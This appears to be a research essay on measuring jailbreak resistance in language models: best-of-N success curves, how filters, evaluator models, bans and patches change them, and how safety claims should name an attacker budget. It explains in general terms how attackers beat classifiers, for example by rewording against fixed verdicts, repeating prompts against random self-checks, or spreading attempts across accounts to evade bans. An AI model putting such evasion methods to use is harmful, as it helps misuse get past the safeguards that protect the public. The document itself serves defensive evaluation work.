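Timm and colleagues describe the gain as roughly tenfold, but the experts had half as many tries, so the gain per try was larger. The experts mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random search. The two searches' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of area and vulnerable model. The experts were therefore more like the faster fuzzer than the reader of source code, and the correlation suggests that a cheap random search can at least find the areas where a vulnerable model is weakest.

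For the other two models, the rule of three puts the share of universal jailbreaks below 0.3% among random combinations and 0.6% among expert-guided ones. These bounds don't cover attacks that adapt to the model's answers, because the test excluded them.

*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) tested more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models, with attackers that imitated human red-teamers. More capable models were better attackers, but their success fell once the target was more capable than the attacker. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* found that methods that rewrite prompts used computing power more efficiently than those based on numerical optimization.

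If the gap in capability matters this much, a developer's test goes out of date when attackers get better models, even if the tested model stays the same. But the developer usually has its strongest model before anyone outside does, and can use it as the attacker in its tests. Project Glasswing gave software defenders the same kind of head start.

### Intercept, exponent and budget

A defence could change three quantities in the fitted curve −log(ASR) = aN^(−b). Making every attempt less likely to work raises a, which sets the intercept. Making the hardest requests much harder to jailbreak lengthens the tail of hard requests and lowers the exponent b. Rate limits, bans and patches reduce N, the attacker's budget, without changing the curve.

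The table applies one defence of each kind to the curve for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with b ≈ 0.28. The filter divides every p by ten. The longer hard tail halves the exponent only beyond 100 attempts. The limit stops the attacker after 1,000 attempts on each request.

| Defence | ASR if the attacker plans 10,000 attempts per request | ASR if the attacker plans a million | Attempts per request for 90% |
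|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 78% | 93% | 220,000 |
| Filter | 63% | 88% | 2.2 million |
| Longer hard tail | 63% | 78% | 490 million |
| Limit of 1,000 attempts | 63% | 63% | out of reach |

A test with 10,000 attempts per request couldn't distinguish these defences, but they differ greatly against an attacker with more money. The filter multiplies the attacker's costs by ten at every success rate. At a quarter of a cent per attempt, that means spending $250 instead of $25 on a difficult request, which is not much of an obstacle. With the longer hard tail, reaching a 90% ASR would cost more than a million dollars per request. The limit is the strongest defence in the table, but only if it holds, because an attacker who gets round it with ten accounts has 10,000 attempts again and an ASR of 78%.

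### Filters and evaluator models

Some defences do little more than move the intercept. SemanticSmooth paraphrases each request five times and decides by majority vote. *Depth, Not Breadth* tested it against a fixed, published way of disguising requests. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, SemanticSmooth cut the success rate of a single attempt from 50% to 33%. After 100 attempts per request, however, only two to four fewer requests in every 100 were broken. The test even gave SemanticSmooth an unrealistic advantage by showing its internal judge the undisguised request.

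An evaluator model can do much better. *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) places one in front of the model that answers. The evaluator reads each prompt several times, voting each time on whether it is dangerous or an attempted jailbreak. The system blocks the prompt if more than a third of the votes flag it. The paper tests Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the evaluator with five votes and the much smaller Llama-3-8B with 25.

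Both evaluators blocked all 1,045 successful best-of-N prompts that Hughes and colleagues published, and at least 99.5% of the altered prompts in every other set. Of 250 ordinary prompts, Claude blocked none and Llama blocked one.

Armstrong and colleagues expect such an evaluator to make best-of-N jailbreaking about 500 times harder without changing the exponent. That would follow if the evaluator missed one prompt in 500 regardless of the request. On the Claude 3.5 Sonnet curve, 10,000 attempts would then reach an ASR of about 25%, the same as 20 attempts without the evaluator. Reaching 78% would take five million attempts.

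But the seven altered prompts that Claude let through came from only four of the 159 requests, and three of them were versions of a single request for racist abuse. The two sets containing those three should have included about 16 versions of that request, so the evaluator missed roughly one in five. For that request, it made the attack about five times harder, not 500. For most of the others, the test had too few versions to distinguish a miss rate of one in 500 from one in 5,000. An evaluator that is weak on a few requests and nearly perfect on the rest would also lower the exponent, because it would move most requests into the hard tail and leave a few easy to attack.

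The experiment also used prompts from an attacker who had never faced the evaluator. Armstrong and colleagues argue that adapting to it would be difficult, because a prompt must be clear enough for the model to answer and obscure enough for the evaluator to miss. This argument is convincing for scrambled text, but less so when the attacker states everything clearly and lies about the purpose.

Checking the answers as well could help. An evaluator that read only the answers blocked 760 of 1,000 answers that had counted as successful jailbreaks, but it caught all three that had got past the prompt evaluators. This is encouraging, but three cases are too few to establish much.

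### Fixed verdicts and repeated prompts

The one-target formula assumes that attempts are independent, and a filter can make that false. Suppose a filter lets through one wording in 100, and the model gives a harmful answer to one in ten of the prompts that reach it. On average, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. An attacker who tries 1,000 different wordings has a 63% chance of at least one success. If the filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, an attacker who sends one wording 1,000 times has only a 1% chance, because there is a 99% chance that the filter blocks that wording every time. If the filter makes a new random decision each time, repeating one wording also gives a 63% chance.

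*Depth, Not Breadth* measured both situations on Llama-3.1-8B, with 100 attempts on each of 100 requests. SAGE is a self-check in which the model assesses a request and answers it in the same response, so its verdict is random. LlamaGuard-3 is a separate classifier that gives a fixed verdict on each prompt. The table shows how many of the 100 requests had at least one successful attempt.

| What the attacker sent | No defence | SAGE | LlamaGuard-3 |
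|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original request, repeated | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Random text alterations | 89 | 3 | 16 |
| Disguised request, repeated | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| Disguised request, reworded each time | 99 | 74 | 57 |

Repeating the disguised request succeeded on 67 of the 100 requests under SAGE but only 13 under the classifier. Rewording it each time raised the number of successes to 57 under the classifier and to 74 under SAGE, though the rise under SAGE was within the margin of error.

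The success rate of a single attempt can hide this. Of 10,000 attempts with the repeated disguise on Gemma-2-9B, SAGE stopped 99.8% and the classifier stopped 95.6%. Yet the 20 or so successes against SAGE were spread over 12 requests, while the 440 or so against the classifier were all on the same ten. Another 10,000 attempts would probably break additional requests under SAGE but few or none under the classifier, unless the attacker changed the wording.

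To check whether the random verdict was responsible, the researchers lowered the temperature to 0. The number of requests broken under SAGE fell from 59 to 16 on Llama-3.1-8B, from 17 to 1 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 12 to 0 on Gemma-2-9B. Under SelfDefend, a defence that asks a separate model with a fixed verdict whether a request is harmful, the numbers fell only from 21 to 13, 20 to 16 and 21 to 17. Without any defence, they fell by 12% to 24% because the answers themselves became less random.

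*Depth, Not Breadth* recommends screening requests in a separate, deterministic step. Voting, as in Armstrong and colleagues' evaluator, has a similar effect. If each vote has an 80% chance of going against a prompt, a single vote lets the prompt through one time in five. Taking 25 votes and blocking the prompt when more than a third go against it lets it through less than once in a million times, so an attacker gains little by resubmitting the same prompt.

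A fixed verdict is useful only if the attacker can't easily produce prompts that the classifier treats differently. The researchers tried removing odd characters, capitals and spaces before screening, to reduce all altered versions of a request to one standard form. This failed completely, leaving every request with 100 distinct versions. An attacker's attempts count only if they differ in something the classifier reacts to. Paraphrases of the plain request broke 52 requests under LlamaGuard-3, while random text alterations broke 16, although both supplied about 100 different texts per request.

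### Training and reasoning

Training changes each request's probability of success, p, and can affect easy and hard requests differently. Biroli compared Qwen2.5-7B without safety training to the version its developers had tuned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. He estimated a median p of about 49% for the untuned model and 1.2% for the tuned one. Requests also varied more in difficulty after tuning. A request one standard deviation harder than the median was 1.4 times less likely to succeed than the median one on the untuned model, and 5.8 times less likely on the tuned model.

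These numbers are rough. Biroli used a lenient grader and adjusted the attack's strength separately for each model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. The change in spread is still interesting, because spread matters more than the median at large budgets. Suppose two models both have a median p of 1.8%, but one has the narrowest spread Biroli found among tuned models (a standard deviation of about 0.5 in ln p) and the other has the widest (about 1.8). In his log-normal model, 82% of requests to the narrow model and 71% of requests to the wide one are still unbroken after ten attempts each. After 1,000 attempts, the figures are 0.015% and 5%.

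Biroli concludes that a defender facing large budgets should prefer a wide spread, even though it leaves some requests easy. That would be a bad choice if the easy requests were the dangerous ones. A developer therefore has to check that the most harmful requests are in the hard tail, which an average over the list doesn't show.

Circuit breaking is a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. With 10,000 attempts per request, Hughes and colleagues jailbroke a Llama 3 model with circuit breaking on 52% of requests, compared with 94% for Llama 3.1 8B without it. In a discussion of the paper, Hughes said that circuit breaking changed the exponent "a bit", whereas adversarial training, in which developers train a model on examples of attacks, had not changed the slope at all in earlier work on a different jailbreak method. He expected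 input and output filters to change it significantly, but Armstrong and colleagues expect their evaluator not to change it. The clustered misses suggest that Hughes may be right.

The best comparison for the effect of reasoning before answering is between o1-mini and GPT-4o-mini. The ASR reached 69.2% after 3,000 attempts on o1-mini and 69% after about 150 on GPT-4o-mini, so the attacker needed about 20 times as many attempts against the reasoning model. The two models also differ in other ways, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap, and one point on o1-mini's curve can't show whether the intercept or the exponent changed.

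### Bans, detection and patches

A filter can reveal that an attack is under way even if it rarely stops a determined attacker for good. Suppose the filter blocks 499 of every 500 altered prompts, and the provider closes an account after ten blocked prompts. Each account then gets about ten attempts, so the five million attempts needed for an ASR of 78% in the earlier example would take about 500,000 accounts for each request. Obtaining that many accounts is a much greater obstacle than the price of the attempts.

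Honest users would lose their accounts too, after about 2,500 prompts on average if the evaluator wrongly blocked one ordinary prompt in 250, as Llama did in Armstrong and colleagues' test. To avoid this, the provider would have to count blocked prompts only over a limited period or have someone review them. These defences don't work for a model with downloadable weights, because an attacker can run it on their own machines, without filters or accounts.

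Patching a flaw quickly limits how many attempts attackers can make before it is fixed. Suppose attackers together make 1,000 attempts a day, and each attempt has a 1 in 30,000 chance of finding the flaw. If the developer learns of the flaw and takes two weeks to fix it, the attackers have a 37% chance of finding it before the fix. If the fix takes one day, the chance is about 3%.

Serious open-source flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch, according to Anthropic. By May 22, 2026, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Companies fixing their own code were faster. They patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with the help of Claude Opus 4.7.

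Once a patch is released, attackers can study it to learn where the flaw was and attack users who haven't installed it. Carlini and colleagues tested how well models could turn flaws in Firefox 147 into working attacks, after Mozilla had fixed them in the next version. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. As models improve, users have less time to update before attackers can exploit a patched flaw.

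The provider of a hosted model can update its safeguards for everyone at once, so this delay mostly disappears. The harder problem is making a fix cover more than the attacks that prompted it. Timm and colleagues found ten expert-guided universal jailbreaks for biological threats in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, they found about as many in the newer model as in the older one, or more.

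## How large an attacker budget a safety claim should name

A claim that a model is safe against an attacker with a budget of B attempts rests on five premises:

1. The claim names a harm and a set of requests that could lead to it.
2. The claim names a budget B.
3. Tests limit the chance of success within B attempts, for the search methods the testers tried.
4. This attacker has no better method.
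5. Successes at that rate would cause no more than a stated amount of harm.

The laws of fuzzing and jailbreaking bear mainly on premise 3, but a critic can attack any of the five.

### Objections to the five premises

Developers and attackers disagree about what counts as a failure. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker announced a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 soon after the model's release, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. A definition of failure written in advance would have given both sides a standard to check the claim against.

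The definition also needs a date. In 2026, Anthropic proposed a draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, which measures what a jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have. For example, a jailbreak that let a model discover the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in December 2021 but would score zero today, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

No list can include every request that might lead to harm. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing requests that are particularly easy for attackers or close to innocent uses, since an attacker who fails on those will probably fail on the rest. This is reasonable, but it relies on experts to judge which requests are easiest.

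Premise 2 can fail because some attackers don't have to search. Someone who copies a working jailbreak from a forum needs only a few attempts, so B must include the searching done by everyone whose jailbreaks the attacker can obtain. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets when they cost less than a novice might spend. This removes cheap jailbreaks that are for sale, but not those that people share privately.

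For premise 3, the system testers attack may differ from the one users get. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in its test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

Graders can also miss successes. In a human-labelled sample, the automatic grader that Timm and colleagues used missed 24% of the successful jailbreaks. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on just under 70%, below their 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. A developer can reduce both problems by testing the final version and having people read more of the answers.

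Premise 4 is the weakest, because tests of known methods cannot rule out an unknown one. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique for finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems.

Clymer and colleagues' best reply is to make the claim temporary. In their proposal, the developer keeps a red team searching after release and promises to correct the deployment within a month if the estimated risk approaches the threshold. In their simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards, and the risk takes three months to exceed the threshold. Under this approach, the developer has to notice new methods quickly but doesn't have to anticipate them all. Clymer and colleagues concede that a month is too slow if a jailbreak would let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

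Premise 5 requires an estimate of harm. Clymer and colleagues multiply the expected number of serious misuse attempts per year by the chance that one succeeds and the damage it would do. Safeguards reduce this harm by making each attempt take longer:

P_with(r/Q + E(r)) = P_without(r/Q)

P is the chance of causing the harm after a given time, with or without safeguards. Q is the number of requests a novice can use per day, and E(r) is the time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. Suppose a plan takes 100 answers and a novice can use five a day. The novice needs 20 days without safeguards, or 80 if getting past the safeguards takes another 60. If half of all novices would persist for 20 days but only one in 20 would persist for 80, the safeguards cut the number who get all the answers by a factor of ten.

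This works poorly for harms that require only a few answers, because evading the safeguards a few times may take little extra time. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their safety case is hard to justify for such harms. A developer can then try to argue that the model couldn't help much even if it answered. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this an inability safety case, as opposed to one that relies on safeguards. If the inability argument is right, premise 5 holds for any budget. But the argument is becoming harder to make in biology and chemistry. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, every leading model the institute tested by late 2025 outperformed human experts at solving problems in laboratory experiments.

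### From dollars to attempts

Clymer and colleagues' novice has less than $30,000. How many attempts this buys depends on the price of each, which can be estimated from Timm and colleagues' results. Their random search against Grok 4.5 found 63 universal jailbreaks at an average cost of $58, or about $3,650 in all. It tried 1,000 combinations of techniques on 40 requests each and then tested the promising ones further, so it made at least 40,000 attempts, at an average of at most about 9 cents each. The same calculation for Gemini 3.1 Pro gives at most 13 cents. Both limits are far above the quarter of a cent estimated earlier for GPT-4o, perhaps because the prompts and answers were longer.

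A budget of $30,000 buys 300,000 attempts at 10 cents each, or 12 million at a quarter of a cent. The table uses 10 cents and shows how much a developer would have to spend testing a single request, with no successes, to limit the attacker's chance of success to 5%. The first test cost uses the rule of three, which requires 58 clean attempts for each attempt the attacker can buy. The second assumes that difficulty varies as it did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which reduces the requirement to 5. The novice's budget comes from Clymer and colleagues, and the others are illustrative.

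| Attacker | Budget | Attempts | Test cost, rule of three | Test cost, Claude 3.5 Sonnet prior |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Casual user | $100 | 1,000 | $5,800 | $500 |
| Determined novice | $30,000 | 300,000 | $1.7 million | $150,000 |
| Funded group | $1 million | 10 million | $58 million | $5 million |
| State | $100 million | 1 billion | $5.8 billion | $500 million |

A large developer could afford the rule-of-three test against a novice for a few of the most dangerous requests. Against a funded group, it would probably have to rely on the less certain prior. Against a state, even the cheaper test is unrealistic. A state might also steal the model or train its own, and a limit on attempts through the developer's service would cover neither.

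The same money also buys more or less searching depending on how the attacker spends it. Timm and colleagues estimate the cost of finding a universal jailbreak roughly as

price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate

A careful attacker first tries each candidate jailbreak on eight requests and tests it on about a hundred more only if it succeeds on at least half. For Grok 4.5, this attacker would spend $102 to $206 per area of misuse, excluding biology, where the search found no universal jailbreak. An attacker who runs the full test on every candidate would spend $719 to $954. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, again excluding biology, the careful attacker would spend $307 to $581 and the other $1,900 to $6,200. A safety claim that gives the attacker's budget in dollars should therefore also describe the search method.

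Where Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak, they say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find one. But they measure the average cost of a search, and a lucky attacker would spend less. If the average were exactly $14,200 and each dollar bought the same chance of success, an attacker with $730 would have a 5% chance. A developer who wants to limit the risk to 5% should name the smaller figure.

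The $14,200 also reflects the size of the test more than the strength of the model. The same figure appears for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in all five areas, and for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology.

Attackers can also switch to an easier model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that someone refused by one model will probably try several others, so overall security depends heavily on the least secure model within reach. Making one model withstand a large attacker budget therefore protects the public mainly against harmful uses for which the less secure models are not capable enough.

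### Many attackers

If each of 14 attackers has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51%. With 100 attackers, it is 99.4%. Jones and colleagues calculate the risk of a whole deployment the same way. If n queries have different chances p₁, p₂, …, pₙ of getting a harmful answer, the chance that at least one gets one is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

However, the attackers' chances are not independent if the 5% comes from uncertainty about how hard a request is. They are all attacking the same request, so they will probably all fail if it is harder than expected, and many will succeed if it is easier. With the Claude 3.5 Sonnet prior, after 5B clean attempts, one attacker with B attempts has a 5% chance of success. A hundred such attackers make 100B attempts in total, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (5/105)^0.28, or 57%.

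The expected number of successful attackers is five in both cases. Clymer and colleagues' measure of expected harm depends on this number, so it doesn't change with the correlation. The measure would change if attackers shared what they found, because they could all then use a single discovery. A developer who expects sharing should set B to the attackers' combined number of attempts and count the harm from everyone who might use the result.

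### Averages, exponents and single requests

Suppose a developer makes 1,000 attempts on each request in a list, measures an attack success rate (ASR) of 20%, and is willing to accept 50%. If −log(ASR) follows a power law with exponent b, the claim can name a budget of

B = 1,000 × (log 0.2 / log 0.5)^(1/b)

attempts per request. For the models tested by Hughes and colleagues, b ranged from about 0.25 to 0.47. The budget is 29,000 attempts at the lower value and 6,000 at the higher one. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* comes with software that estimates the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen ASR. The paper warns that the fitted values depend on the requests and the attack and are "not universal constants".

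A developer can also set a safe budget without knowing the exponent b. If p stays constant for each request, making k times as many attempts multiplies the ASR by at most k. In this example, the ASR therefore stays at or below 50% for up to 2,500 attempts per request.

The same rule shows that the power law must fail at low success rates. With b = 0.28 and an ASR of 1%, the formula predicts that doubling the attempts would more than double the ASR, to 2.25%, which is impossible. For this exponent, the law cannot hold below an ASR of about 3%. Claims about severe harms usually need success rates at least that low, so we can't simply extend a curve fitted to models that attackers often break to cover those claims.

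A developer can use the proportional limit to test whether the ASR is low. Suppose the developer makes n attempts on each of R randomly chosen requests and none succeeds. By the rule of three, the ASR after n attempts is at most 3/R, with 95% confidence. The ASR after B attempts, where B is at least n, is therefore at most 3B/(Rn). This bound is 5% when the total number of attempts, R × n, is 60B, which the developer can reach with B attempts on each of 60 requests or B/10 on each of 600.

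That is almost the same amount of testing as the 58B needed for one severe request, but the list test limits only the average over similar requests. To support a separate claim for each of 159 requests, the developer would need about 9,200B attempts.

An attacker who wants one particular answer can use the whole budget on that request. On the power-law curve for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 300,000 attempts spread evenly over 159 requests would succeed on about two thirds of them. If the attacker used all 300,000 on one request picked at random, the chance of success would be about 91%. A safety claim about a severe request should therefore assume that the attacker uses the whole budget on that request.

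### The comparison with cryptography

Cryptographers already state how much work an attack requires. A system has a security level of k bits if the best known attack takes about 2^k operations. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, so an attacker who makes a billion guesses has a chance of about 1 in 3 × 10^29 of finding it. Each added bit doubles the work of trying every key but adds almost none for the user.

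Resistance to jailbreaks can be measured on the same scale. To limit a novice with 300,000 attempts to a 5% chance of success, a request needs a p of at most 1 in 5.8 million, or about 22 bits. The same limit for a state with a billion attempts requires about 34 bits. These levels are low by cryptographic standards, but demonstrating them by testing takes many attempts. A cipher's designer knows the number of keys without trying any, while a developer who relies on testing has to make enough attempts to show that p is small. Each additional bit therefore doubles the number of attempts needed for the test as well as for the attack.

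Each further bug found by fuzzing multiplies the attacker's work by a roughly constant factor, as each bit of a key does, so this exponential growth resembles a security level. But the designer chooses the length of a key, whereas the number of bugs to look for is up to the attacker, and many attackers need only one.

Security levels in cryptography are not guarantees either. Nobody has proved that the widely used ciphers have no attack faster than the known ones, and cryptographers have abandoned other systems after someone found such an attack. Their confidence in a cipher comes from its mathematical structure and from years of failed public attacks on a fixed, published design. Outsiders have much less time to study a commercial AI model before its developer replaces it, and they usually can't inspect its safeguards.

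A fitted curve isn't enough to justify confidence in a safety claim, because even a perfect fit describes only one search method at the budgets tested. A different method may succeed easily on the same requests, and the curve may change at larger budgets.

### What developers and evaluators measure

Evaluators of safeguards often measure effort in hours of expert work. The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to find a publicly known jailbreak and apply it to the first system. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so it learns more from how long an attack takes than from whether the attack succeeds.

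However, a single search gives only a rough measurement. If the time to success varies as in the one-target formula, seven hours is compatible with an average from about two hours to more than five days, and ten minutes with an average of up to three hours. These ranges overlap, so the times alone leave some doubt about the difference between the systems. The stronger evidence is that a known jailbreak was enough to break the first system, while breaking the second required a new one.

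The time a jailbreak takes can depend as much on the kind of harm as on the model. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours, while those for other harmful content took ten minutes. The six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, which the American think tank CNAS (2026) dates to April 2026, was for cybersecurity. A developer should therefore not use the time measured for its best-defended area to describe the whole model.

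Bug bounties and organized red-teaming also produce totals in hours. The title of a 2025 Anthropic paper on its safety classifiers includes the phrase "thousands of hours of red teaming." Such a total is hard to interpret without knowing how the testers divided the work. Nearly 3,000 hours without a jailbreak would support a claim about one similar attacker with 50 hours if the total came from 59 people who each searched alone for 50 hours, but not if it came from a team that shared its discoveries.

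Results reported at several attempt counts, such as Anthropic's prompt injection results for Claude Opus 4.6, are easier to compare with an attacker budget. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes a benchmark that compares a system's safety in ordinary use and under attack. The difference depends partly on the number of attempts, so a reported score should include that number.

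Anthropic's draft severity scale scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero on the last criterion. The scale doesn't use a number of attempts. Timm and colleagues' Minimal Standard, a proposed minimum for AI developers, doesn't set an attacker budget either. It requires models to withstand known and easily discovered jailbreaks from a list of common techniques, and Timm and colleagues stress that meeting it doesn't guarantee security.

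### Attempts, time or detection

Stating an attacker budget makes safety claims comparable and possible to refute, since a claim fails if someone breaks the model for less than the stated budget. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* criticizes AI companies for describing their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with its predecessor. Such comparisons can show improvement, but not whether the model is secure enough.

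Others have good reasons to measure time and skill instead. An expert who thinks for an hour and sends three prompts may be more dangerous than a program that sends 10,000. Clymer and colleagues measure time partly because the time an attack takes affects whether a novice gives up. But time is a poor measure of automated attacks, because an attacker can run a hundred searches at once.

Detection can also matter more than an attacker's resources. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. If they are right, better reporting could shorten the time an attacker has to use a jailbreak, with less effort than a much larger test would take to reduce p. Better reporting wouldn't help against a jailbreak that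 only its user knows about and that the developer's monitoring misses.

The UK AI Security Institute makes a related case for measuring how long safeguards delay misuse. As models with a given ability become cheaper to build, it becomes harder to ensure that they all have strong safeguards. Protecting the leading models still gives society time to prepare, which the institute calls an "adaptation buffer". A safety claim based on this argument would state how long a dangerous capability would stay hard to obtain.

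These measures can be combined, because money, time and bans all limit the number of attempts. The table shows how this might work for Clymer and colleagues' novice over two weeks. All the assumptions except the $30,000 are illustrative.

| Limit | Assumption | Attempts |
|---|---|---:|
| Time, automated search | One attempt per second | 1.2 million |
| Money | $30,000 at 10 cents per attempt | 300,000 |
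| Time, searching by hand | One attempt per minute, eight hours a day | 6,720 |
| Bans | 100 accounts, ten attempts on each | 1,000 |

The lowest limit that applies to the attacker sets B. With an automated search and no bans, that limit is the novice's money, and B is 300,000. If the bans work as assumed, B falls to 1,000, and the cost of the rule-of-three test for one request falls from $1.7 million to $5,800. Preventing repeated attempts can therefore make a claim much easier to support.

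The developer still has to show that the bans work. Clymer and colleagues propose testing them separately. Their main red team keeps its accounts but receives a time penalty whenever the system would have banned it. Another team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account, and this determines the penalty. Experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't use.

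A developer could then claim that, for one month, a novice with $30,000, 100 accounts and the jailbreak methods public on the test date has at most a 5% chance of getting any of ten specified answers. By the rule of three, supporting this claim takes 58,000 attempts on each request without a single success, which costs $58,000 in all. If the novice could obtain 1,000 accounts instead of 100, the test would have to be ten times as large.
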